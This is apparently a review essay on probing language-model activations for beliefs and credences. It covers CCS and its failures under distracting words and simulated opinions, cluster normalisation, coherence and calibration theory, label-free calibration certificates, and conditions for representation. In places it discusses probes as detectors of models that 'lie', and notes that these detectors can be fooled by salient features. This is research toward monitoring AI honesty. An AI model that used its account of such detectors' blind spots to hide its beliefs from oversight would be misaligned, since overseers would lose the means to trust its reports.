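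Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, because a sigmoid only approaches those values, so a companion theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any rule $g$, there is a new probe that answers every question according to $g$ and has the same loss. The new probe keeps the original outputs where the original answer agrees with $g$ and replaces each of the two outputs by 1 minus itself where it disagrees. For example, the outputs (0.9, 0.2) become (0.1, 0.8). Each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1, and the smallest of the four numbers in the corrected confidence term is 0.1 in both cases, so the loss is 0.02 before and after. The theorem requires the corrected, symmetric confidence term. With the original term, the loss in this example would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

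The theorems prove that such probes exist, but as Farquhar and colleagues point out, they do not prove that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. A probe for the even-letters rule has to give opposite outputs to two texts that contain the same question, so it needs a feature that combines the letter count with the answer word, such as "even and Yes, or odd and No". The activations may not contain such a feature. The theorems do show that the loss alone cannot explain CCS's successes. An explanation also has to include what Farquhar and colleagues call inductive biases, which can depend on the model, the prompt and the optimisation method.

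Restricting probes to be linear gives only limited protection against arbitrary fits. Schouten and Bloem note that a training set can easily have fewer examples than an activation has dimensions. A linear probe can then usually fit almost any labelling of the training questions, although an arbitrary fit should fail on new questions. They also found that CCS gives unstable results on some real datasets. On SNLI, which tests inferences between sentences, they trained probes from 30 random starting points on activations at the answer word. Accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. They attribute this kind of unreliability to datasets whose pairs fail to isolate a single contrasting feature.

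### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test whether training goes wrong in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to their prompts. They used three models: Chinchilla-70B (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. The main datasets were IMDb film reviews, BoolQ's yes-or-no questions about passages, and DBpedia's topic classification. They trained CCS from 50 random starts and compared it with two methods that don't use the laws of probability. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation and which Burns and colleagues had also tried. The other was k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters.

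In the simplest experiment, a random half of the prompts ended with the added word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed", with the same word in both texts of a pair. The unsupervised methods had classified IMDb reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50%, which is chance. PCA, k-means and a substantial number of the CCS runs instead separated banana prompts from shed prompts with 100% accuracy. These probes therefore measured neither the truth about the reviews nor Chinchilla's credences, since an irrelevant word is unlikely to have changed those credences, and the model's activations still separated positive from negative reviews, though less prominently.

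The effect varied across models and datasets. On DBpedia with Chinchilla, PCA and k-means still found the right topic, while CCS sometimes found the topic and sometimes the random word. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, although some of its CCS runs also learned to detect the random word.

Random nouns are an unrealistic distraction, so another experiment used a character's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone copies, and after the review it randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". It then asked for the model's own view. With Chinchilla on IMDb, CCS and the other unsupervised methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern across the other models and datasets, though with T5-FLAN-XXL they had to state Alice's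 view five times to produce it.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that two explanations fit this result equally well. The probes may detect the beliefs of a simulated character, or they may only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the answer word at the end of the text.

A subtler experiment avoids that problem by never stating Alice's view of the final text. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company. With Chinchilla on DBpedia, almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts but did relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate. The CCS result is the paper's best evidence that a probe can follow a character's opinion, but it is also the least robust. The effect did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, and Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm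 for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, failed to reproduce it on three models.

CCS and PCA also agreed more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Since PCA doesn't use the laws of probability, this adds to the evidence that those laws contribute little to CCS's results.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods with richer consistency checks to avoid distractions like "Banana" but to remain vulnerable to simulated opinions. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe. If those beliefs are consistent, they will pass any consistency check. There may be many such features, which could also complicate any plan to list all the truth-like features and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs.

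### Removing distractions by clustering

A feature that only detects the word "Banana" should violate the negation law, because the word appears in both texts of a pair and the feature has the same value in both. Laurito and colleagues explain that "Banana" can still mislead CCS because models also seem to represent combinations of features, such as "Banana" together with "positive". Suppose that, along some direction, the activation of the "positive" text exceeds that of the "negative" text by 3 in banana prompts and by 1 in shed prompts. Ordinary normalisation removes the average gap of 2, leaving a gap of +1 in banana pairs and −1 in shed pairs. The two texts in every pair now have different values along this direction, and the word determines which is higher, so a probe along it can have a low loss.

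Their remedy, cluster normalisation, starts by averaging the two activations in each pair. Truth and the answer word take opposite values in the two texts, so they should cancel out and leave what the texts have in common. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, ideally with banana pairs in one group and shed pairs in another, and the method normalises each group separately. In the example, it removes the distraction by subtracting 3 from the gap in banana pairs and 1 from the gap in shed pairs.

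Laurito and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B using IMDb reviews. The figures are average accuracies in predicting each review's sentiment.

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
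| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The gains are large except for PCA with Alice's opinion, and averages over six models also improve with random words. Alice had less influence here than in the earlier experiments. Most CCS runs with ordinary normalisation fell to about chance on sentiment, but only a few followed Alice.

The method works because the distractions are the same in both texts of a pair. But a simulated person's belief about the statement flips between the two texts, just as truth does. It cancels out in the average, so the clustering cannot detect it and the normalisation leaves it in place. Coherence tests cannot exclude such beliefs either.

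Laurito and colleagues acknowledge this limit and demonstrate a related one with CommonClaim, a dataset that includes many common misconceptions. CCS averaged 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, it averaged 0.65 and 0.76. A supervised probe scored 0.81 with both prompts, so the activations contained the relevant information each time, but what CCS found in them still depended on the prompt.

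### More probes and more statements

Hess and Levine propose a way to apply the laws of probability to many statements and several layers at once. They define the incoherence of a set of values $q$ as its smallest total dissimilarity from any coherent set $p$:

$$L^*(q) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} \sum_i \ell(p_i, q_i)$$

If $\ell(p,q) = 2(p-q)^2$, the incoherence for a statement and its negation equals the consistency term of CCS. For example, the nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.2) is (0.7, 0.3), so the incoherence is $2(0.1)^2 + 2(0.1)^2 = 0.04$, which is also $(0.6+0.2-1)^2$. The general version trains a separate probe at each layer, applies the probes to several wordings of several related statements, and compares all the outputs with a single coherent set of probabilities. Three layers, four wordings and the three answers about Brazil would give 36 outputs.

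Hess and Levine hypothesise that a model's beliefs, where they exist, arise from a bundle of internal heuristics that sometimes conflict. If the probes' outputs are close to coherent, they would be inclined to say that the model has beliefs. Those beliefs can be uncertain, since probes that all give 0.5 to heads on a coin toss agree perfectly. If the outputs are far from coherent, the model may have no belief about the matter, or the probes may have found the wrong heuristics.

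This design is better suited to measuring credence than CCS is. Varying the wording should remove shallow features, such as the presence of the word "not", and the squared dissimilarity doesn't penalise a probe for intermediate values. It also allows some incoherence. But in the Brazil example, the model's credences (0.7, 0.3, 0.2) have an incoherence of 0.027, while the forecast of people's answers has none. If the model also represents that forecast, training would favour the forecast over the model's credences. Checking several layers and wordings may not change this, because the forecast could be just as stable across them.

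The corrected values also depend on the choice of dissimilarity. Hess and Levine take estimates of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99 for three events, exactly one of which will occur. A logarithmic dissimilarity changes the last estimate to 0.89, while swapping the formula's two inputs changes it to 0.66. They recommend the first version for someone correcting their own forecast and the second for combining independent sources. Probes at different layers of one model don't clearly fit either description, and both sets of corrected values are coherent, so the laws of probability don't determine which to use. Hess and Levine only propose applying the approach to language models, so their work isn't yet evidence that it finds credences.

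### Consistency methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods add similar constraints. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) describes a way to judge a model's reasoning without labels. It keeps the negation law from CCS, requires consistent values for lines of reasoning that reach the same answer, and adds a constraint across different answers. This last constraint resembles the three-answer test for Brazil. A forecast of which answer people would give could also satisfy constraints of this kind.

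Internal coherence maximisation, the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. Wen and colleagues also tested it on a task they expected it to fail, which was to choose the better of two poems when the "right" choice was always the one that mentioned the sun. This preference is perfectly consistent, since it never ranks each of two poems above the other. Yet with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the algorithm did no better than random guessing, so consistency wasn't enough to lead it to the preference. Wen and colleagues explain that the preference isn't *salient*, meaning that it isn't part of the model's own concept of a good poem.

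A method that depends on salience will fail if something other than truth is more salient. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 models to test CCS, PCA, prompting methods and probes trained on easier tasks. One dataset labels political statements for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the prompt specifies which to judge. Most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt specified correctness. On comments from a news site, they tended to pick up toxicity even when the prompt specified another feature.

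Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data, because in practice most examples may be of one kind, as when nearly all the commands in a computer log are harmless. CCS is vulnerable to imbalance because of its normalisation. If every "Yes" text in the training set is true, truth coincides with the answer word, and subtracting the averages removes both. None of the methods they tested worked reliably with imbalanced training sets.

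Their remaining test comes closest to testing credence. They mixed solutions to maths problems with value judgements typical of liberals or conservatives. They think a good method should give extreme scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the value judgements. The existing methods all did significantly worse on this mixture than on ordinary data. Ensembles of probes, and hybrids that add labels from easier tasks, helped only partly. The test still measures the methods against what the researchers think a model should be unsure about. If Llama has a firm political opinion, a perfect credence probe would give that opinion an extreme score and do badly on the test.

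## Does calibration pick out credence, or correct it?

Unlike coherence, which is about whether probabilities are consistent with each other, calibration is about whether they match the world. A model's probabilities are calibrated if 70% of the statements it gives 0.7 are true, 90% of those it gives 0.9 are true, and so on. But a credence is a fact about the model, so training that makes a probe's outputs match the world may replace the model's credence with a better estimate.

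### Stated probabilities and frequencies

Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), explains calibration with a weather forecaster. For all the days on which the forecaster gave rain a chance of about 30%, we calculate the proportion on which it rained. Plotting this proportion for every forecast value gives a curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal. The check requires only a record of whether it rained each day, not a "true probability" of rain, so it also works for statements such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which are either true or false.

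A common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by their probability and averages the gaps between probability and frequency:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, out of $N$, $\text{conf}(b)$ is their mean probability, and $\text{acc}(b)$ is the proportion that are correct. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to 60 statements, of which 70% are true, and 0.6 to 40 statements, of which 60% are true. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

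Very different sets of probabilities can pass this check. Dawid notes that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated, although his forecast is the same for wet and dry days. If half the statements in a test set are true, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has an ECE of 0, and so does a perfect probe for world truth. Calibration alone therefore can't identify credence, and if the model is overconfident, its credences fail the check.

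### What the Brier score rewards

Supervised training normally uses a strictly proper scoring rule, which rewards calibration and also rewards telling true statements from false ones. The simplest is the Brier score, the squared difference between the output $r$ and the label (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a group of statements all look the same to the probe, and a fraction $q$ of them are true. If the probe outputs $r$ for each of them, its average penalty is

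$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $r$, so the penalty is lowest at $r = q$. (A logarithmic penalty has the same best output.) A probe's only evidence about a statement $x$ is the activation $\phi(x)$, so the ideal probe outputs the frequency of truth given that activation:

$$p^*(x) = \Pr(x \text{ is true} \mid \phi(x))$$

Real probes only approximate this, because hardly any two statements have the same activation.

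The same algebra explains why proper scoring rules are known for eliciting honest opinions. A forecaster with credence $c$ who wants a low penalty calculates the expected penalty using $c$ in place of $q$, and finds that reporting $c$ minimises it. But training a probe involves no such forecaster. An optimisation algorithm chooses the probe's outputs to reduce a penalty computed from the labels, so the model's credence can affect those outputs only through the information it leaves in the activations.

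### Right 70% of the time at 0.9

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of 1,000 statements, 700 of which are true, and nothing in its activations helps separate the true ones from the false ones. One probe outputs the model's credence, 0.9, and another outputs the fraction of statements that are true, 0.7.

| Probe's output | Penalty on the 700 true statements | Penalty on the 300 false statements | Average Brier score |
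| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 (the frequency) | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 (the model's credence) | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Training on labels will therefore move the probe from 0.9 to 0.7. The faithful probe, which outputs 0.9, has an expected penalty 0.04 higher $((0.9-0.7)^2)$ because it reproduces the model's overconfidence. If the model's credence of 0.9 were correct, the order would be reversed, with an expected penalty of 0.09 for an output of 0.9 and 0.13 for an output of 0.7.

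Levinstein and Herrmann attribute the mismatch to training, which penalises the probe, but not the model, for the probe's outputs. They compare the probe to someone who is rewarded for forecasting stock prices accurately. His only source is an uncle whose tips are systematically wrong, so he does best by reversing them. If stocks that the uncle rates 90% likely to rise do so only 10% of the time, the forecaster should give them a 10% chance. His forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice and may be perfectly calibrated, but they are the opposite of what the uncle thinks.

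Training for calibration can thus recover a model's credences only if they are already calibrated, and sometimes not even then. In a modified example, the model's credence is 0.7, which matches the overall frequency of true statements. Half the statements are about geography, where 90% are true, and half are about medicine, where 50% are true. If the activations reveal the topic, a probe that outputs 0.9 for geography and 0.5 for medicine has an average penalty of 0.17, while a probe that outputs the model's credence has a penalty of 0.21. The second probe does worse, even though the model is well calibrated, because the activations contain information about the truth that the credence doesn't reflect. The 0.9 and 0.5 need not be the model's credences, because activations can carry the topic of a sentence without the model ever using it to judge how reliable its own opinions are.

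### Hidden confidence or repaired confidence?

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model that closely resembles the overconfident one in the example. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of the language model Qwen3-8B with further training in forecasting. It reads a question about a future event along with news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a probability. When it stated a probability of 0.93, its answer was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 0.75, 44% of the time. Its stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated.

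Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether its final answer would be correct. They repeated this on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing the models. They measured AUROC as well as ECE. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5.

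| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probe for the forecasting model also stayed better calibrated on news sources it hadn't trained on, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera questions.

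Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the probe recovers a well-calibrated confidence that the model's stated figures distort. On this interpretation, the model's credence is about 0.7 when its stated confidence is 0.93. Alternatively, the model's credence may be 0.93, and the probe may have learned from the labels to correct it. A lookup table that replaced 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would also reduce the calibration error, but that would not show that the model's credence was 0.70 or 0.44. Such a table would leave AUROC unchanged because it preserves the order of the answers. The probe's AUROC for the forecasting model is almost the same as that of the stated confidence, as expected if the probe corrects the model's credence, although two signals with equal AUROC can still rank individual answers differently.

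For the GLM models, the probe has a higher AUROC than the stated confidence, so it must have used information that the stated confidence lacks. (For GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage is no longer statistically clear once Sarfati and colleagues remove runs whose reasoning revealed the answer.) That information could be a hidden credence or a cue such as the type of question, which helps predict errors as topic did in the geography and medicine example.

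The design of the probe also affected its calibration. Probes that used an attention mechanism to combine activations from different tokens separated right from wrong answers about as well as the chosen design, but remained overconfident. The two designs give different estimates of the model's confidence, and Sarfati and colleagues chose between them by comparing those estimates with actual outcomes. This is a sensible way to choose a forecasting tool, but if the model really were overconfident, it would favour the wrong probe for measuring its credence.

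In another experiment, they removed a genuine news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, and compared the change in a similar probe's output with the change in the stated probability. Across 1,792 cases, the two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, often even when the written reasoning gave no sign of the change. The probe is clearly connected to whatever produces the forecast, but its output would also move with the stated probability if it were just a corrected version of that probability.

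There is some evidence that the forecaster's stated confidence is stable. A larger version of the forecaster gave nearly the same confidence with and without written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the main test questions. This could reflect a settled opinion, in which case the probe corrects it, or only a habit of wording. The evidence fits the view that the probe corrects the model's credence at least as well as the view that it finds a hidden one, and measuring calibration more precisely wouldn't show which is right.

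In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already linked the success of probes to calibration. They asked why probes are often more accurate than a model's own answers, a gap some researchers had interpreted as a sign that models "lie". They trained supervised linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J and compared them with the probabilities the models gave to each answer. With GPT-J, the probe was far more accurate on CREAK, a collection of crowdsourced factual claims (71.0% against 50.4%), but hardly better on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ (62.5% against 61.8%).

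They then sorted the disagreements by confidence. In "confabulation", the model is wrong, often confidently, while the probe is unsure. In "deception", a label they use without implying any intent, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. They also found "heterogeneity", where the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers, rather than from cases where the probe was confident of a truth that the model failed to output.

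Liu and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Both models are now very old, but the result shows how easily the benefit of labels can be mistaken for access to a model's unstated beliefs.

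### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Calibration would be a better guide to credence if rational opinions were bound to be calibrated. Dawid proved a theorem that seems to promise this. His forecaster has a coherent probability distribution $\Pi$ over everything he might observe. Each day he learns whether the last event occurred and gives a probability for the next one. Someone then selects days for a test, using any rule that relies only on information available before each day's outcome, such as "all days with a forecast close to 0.3". Among the selected days up to day $k$, let $\pi_k$ be the average forecast and $p_k$ the proportion on which the event occurred. The theorem states that if the number of selected days grows without limit, then

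$$p_k - \pi_k \to 0 \quad \text{with } \Pi\text{-probability } 1$$

The theorem implies that the forecaster is certain his forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run. But $\Pi$ is his own distribution, so the theorem describes only what he expects. If he is sure that a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads on each flip, whatever the earlier flips, but the real chance is 70%, he will forecast 0.9 forever. His forecasts will be coherent but 0.2 too high, and the theorem will still hold because he expects 90% of the flips to land heads.

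Dawid also describes when the expectation comes true. The forecaster must consider a family of hypotheses that includes the right one, must not rule it out in advance, and must be able to identify it from the data. If he starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, then after $r$ heads in $n$ flips his forecast is $(r+1)/(n+2)$. After 70 heads in 100 flips, this is 71/102, or about 0.70.

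No prior distribution can guarantee calibration in every possible world. Oakes (1985) proved that no prior is "self-calibrating" in Dawid's sense. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 0.5, then it rains on every day with a low forecast and on no day with a high one, whatever method produced the forecasts.

Dawid considers his theorem an embarrassment for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks has a 50% chance of being exceeded, and it is exceeded on 80% of days. He ought to doubt his forecasts. But if he is coherent, he must dismiss the evidence as bad luck, because his own distribution gives systematic miscalibration a probability of zero. Adjusting his next forecast to fit his record would be incoherent, since that forecast already took the record into account. This counts against treating a recalibrated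 number as what the forecaster thought all along.

The theorem depends on feedback, which a language model with fixed weights doesn't receive as it works through a list of factual questions. Without feedback, even a coherent assessor may not expect to be calibrated. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that when events are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probabilities, an assessor without feedback expects to be calibrated on them only if he regards them as independent. Suppose he knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks both are equally likely. His credence in heads is coherent at 0.5 for every flip, but he is certain that the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1. A model could be in a similar position with statements that all depend on the same doubtful source.

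*The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequency as a standard and proposes a definition under which every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. Under that definition, calibration can't be used to choose between coherent features, since all of them would pass.

### What logic can refute without labels

Unsupervised probes are meant for questions without labels, so it matters how far we can check calibration without them. Kato (2026) shows in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that the answers to logically related questions can sometimes prove that a predictor is miscalibrated, but never that it is calibrated.

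Suppose a predictor always gives 0.8 to "A?" and also 0.8 to "not A?". If A is true with frequency $q$, the two answers are wrong by $|0.8 - q|$ and $|0.8 - (1-q)|$. These errors add up to at least 0.6 whatever $q$ is, so the average error is at least 0.3. We can work this out without knowing when A was true, but we can't tell from it which answer is wrong. The answer to "A?" is exactly right if $q$ is 0.8, and the answer to "not A?" is exactly right if $q$ is 0.2. Kato proves that no such bound applies to a single chosen question unless we assume something about the other questions or logic alone settles the answer.

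The bound can also be interpreted as a bet in which each answer is a ticket price, as in a Dutch book. A bettor who sells both tickets at 0.8 collects 1.6 and pays out 1, a sure profit of 0.3 per ticket. Unlike in a Dutch book, this bettor trades on a long stream of inputs. Calibration groups answers by their value, so the stake on each ticket may depend only on its price. Kato proves that if the answers take finitely many values, the largest average profit the bettor can guarantee without knowing any outcomes equals the smallest calibration error the answers allow.

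This restriction on the stakes is why incoherent answers can be calibrated. In one of Kato's counterexamples, a predictor receives two kinds of input equally often.

| Input | Answer to "A?" | Answer to "not A?" | Is A true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First kind | 0 | 0.5 | never |
| Second kind | 1 | 0.5 | always |

"A?" gets 0 or 1 and "not A?" always gets 0.5, so each pair of answers adds up to 0.5 or 1.5 and is incoherent. Yet each question's answers are perfectly calibrated, because A is never true when "A?" gets 0 and always true when it gets 1, and "not A" is true half the time. A bettor could guarantee a profit by buying both tickets when they cost 0.5 together and selling both when they cost 1.5. But "not A" has the same price both times, so the rules require the same stake in it, which rules out the guaranteed profit.

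An audit that only measures incoherence can therefore overstate how much calibration error can be proved without labels. Kato extends the example with two more kinds of input, answered (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25), so that all four kinds are equally common. The average distance from coherence is then 3/16 per question, but the calibration error that can be proved without labels is only 1/16.

The opposite counterexample, a predictor that is coherent on every input but badly miscalibrated, is more serious for belief probes. The model with credence 0.9 in statements that are true 70% of the time is an example if it gives their negations 0.1. The two tickets together cost exactly 1, so no bettor can make a sure profit, and Kato's lower bound is 0. Even a large error can't be detected from the answers if it is coherent.

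Kato calls a lower bound on the calibration error a certificate, and tested whether certificates are large enough to be useful in practice. The exact bound is unstable. If the two answers of 0.5 in the counterexample become 0.499 and 0.501, the bettor can tell from the price which kind of input they face, and the bound jumps from 0 to just over 0.25. Kato therefore allowed only stakes that change gradually with the price in the experiments.

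Four systems sorted texts from AG News (four topics) and DBpedia (14 topics). On AG News, each system chose among the topics and separately answered whether a text was about each topic and whether it was not, which made 12 probabilities per text. The DBpedia version also asked about combinations of topics. Kato fixed the analysis in advance and planned eight certificates, but after a pilot, one system didn't qualify for the main test on DBpedia. The other seven certificates were all positive.

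| System | AG News | DBpedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, a commercial decision model | 0.029 | not tested |
| Eikos-4B, an open decision model | 0.095 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, the base model of Eikos | 0.185 | 0.194 |
| DeBERTa, a text classifier | 0.070 | 0.032 |

Each of the seven figures is a lower bound on the average calibration error over a set of questions, and all seven bounds hold jointly with 95% confidence. Where Kato also estimated the error from labels, the bound was between about half and nine tenths of the estimate, so on these tasks much of the miscalibration could be detected by logic alone.

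The systems were ordinary predictors, but the method would also apply to a probe's outputs. A positive certificate would then show that the outputs are miscalibrated, but not that the probe has misread the model, because the model's own credences may be incoherent. Making the outputs coherent can improve the Brier score, but Kato shows that it can also increase the calibration error.

### A calibrated model in place of labels

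A second source that we have reason to trust makes coherent errors visible. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) correct an accurate but overconfident "primary" model using a weaker "reference" model that they assume is calibrated.

In their example, both models estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The primary model gives 0.1 for half the cases and 0.7 for the other half, an average of 0.4, while the reference model always gives 0.5. They can't both be calibrated, because the investments can't double both 40% and 50% of the time. A trader could buy tickets at the primary model's price and sell them at the reference model's price, gaining 0.4 when the primary model's price is 0.1 and losing 0.2 when it is 0.7. The average profit is 0.1 whatever happens to the investments.

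Kong and colleagues call two predictors mutually calibrated if some possible pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. When no such pattern exists, their method finds the smallest change to the primary model's outputs that makes them compatible with a calibrated reference. With the Brier score, it changes 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.8, which raises the average to 0.5. If the reference is calibrated, this lowers the average squared penalty by 0.01 however the successes are divided between the two groups. They prove that such an improvement is possible exactly when the two predictors are not mutually calibrated. If the predictors are mutually calibrated, the method changes nothing, even if the primary model is miscalibrated.

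Their experiments used instruction-tuned models, which have additional training to follow requests, as the primary models. The reference was each model's base version, from before that training, which tends to be less accurate but better calibrated. They learned the corrections from unlabelled questions and tested them on other questions. The results below are for MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The last column is for temperature scaling, a standard way of adjusting confidence that does use labels.

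| Model family | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | ECE, corrected without labels | ECE, corrected with labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.036 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.045 |

The method greatly reduced the error of the Qwen and Ministral models without lowering their accuracy. It worked less well on LLaMA, and Kong and colleagues think this is because the base model gave so many of its answers low confidence, which made its information poorer. A dummy reference that gave every option the same probability produced much smaller gains, so the specific probabilities the reference assigns matter.

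The guaranteed improvement depends on the assumption that the reference is calibrated, and it shrinks as the reference's own error grows. When prior knowledge about the models is lacking, Kong and colleagues suggest checking the reference with a small labelled sample. Some such assumption is necessary because, as Kato's result about blame shows, you can't tell from a contradiction between two predictors which of them is wrong.

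The corrected outputs are no better a guide to what the primary model believes than the outputs of a label-trained probe. In the investment example, the primary model gave 0.1 and 0.7, the reference gave 0.5, and the method produced 0.2 and 0.8, which neither had given to any investment.

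## What would show that a feature carries credences the model uses?

A feature can be coherent and accurate without being the model's credence. In the question about Brazil's capital, world truth, the model's credence and its forecast of what people would answer were all coherent, and on easy questions all three are usually also accurate. They differ in how the model uses them. A model's credence that it will rain should affect whether it recommends an umbrella, while its forecast of what people would say about the weather should mainly affect its answers to questions about people. Finding out how the model uses a feature can therefore help separate candidates that are all coherent and accurate.

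A probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, notes that activations can contain "leftover" information that no later computation reads. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a general problem for probing, and adds that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from beliefs to probabilities. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte, 2026) sorts scientific ideas of representation into three levels: activity that carries information, activity that carries it in a usable format, and activity that the system uses. An accurate linear probe shows that the information is present and that a simple calculation can extract it, but the model may never perform that calculation.

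### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. Imagine cutting a network at one layer. The layers below turn an input into an activation, and the layers above turn that activation into an output. The conditions are:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
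- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property for some input.

In one of Harding's toy examples, BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some activation represents the word's part of speech, the model relies on that activation, and the activation can be wrong.

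For belief, the relevant property is the truth of a statement. To measure information, a researcher would test how well a probe predicts the truth of new statements. To measure use, they would erase or alter that information and check whether the model's performance changes. To test for misrepresentation, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests copying information from an input that has the property into the activation of one that lacks it. If the feature is a representation, the model should then predictably mistake the second input for one that has the property. For example, we could set the activation for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" along the candidate direction to its value for "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and check whether the model then picks Sydney as the destination when it plans a trip to the Australian parliament.

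The information condition alone favours truth over credence, because a feature that is never wrong gets the best possible score. The misrepresentation condition allows for belief, since a feature can stand for truth and still be wrong about Sydney. But none of the three conditions requires the feature to come in degrees, as credences do, so a feature that is always fully on or fully off could satisfy them all.

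*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions are relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. This matters for credence because we would expect a model to use the same opinion about rain when answering a quiz, planning a picnic and writing a weather report. The paper also rejects the misrepresentation condition, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still reliably lead to success. For example, an animal that flees from every shadow survives even though it is usually wrong about predators.

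It can also be hard to tell when a language model is wrong. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong by the system's own standard, and that a model trained to predict tokens may be doing well by that standard even when its text is false. If many web pages name Sydney as Australia's capital, "Sydney" may be a good prediction. To call the underlying feature mistaken, we need evidence that it represents which city is the capital and not what web pages say. We therefore again have to distinguish the model's credence from its forecast of other people's answers.

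### Four standards for belief

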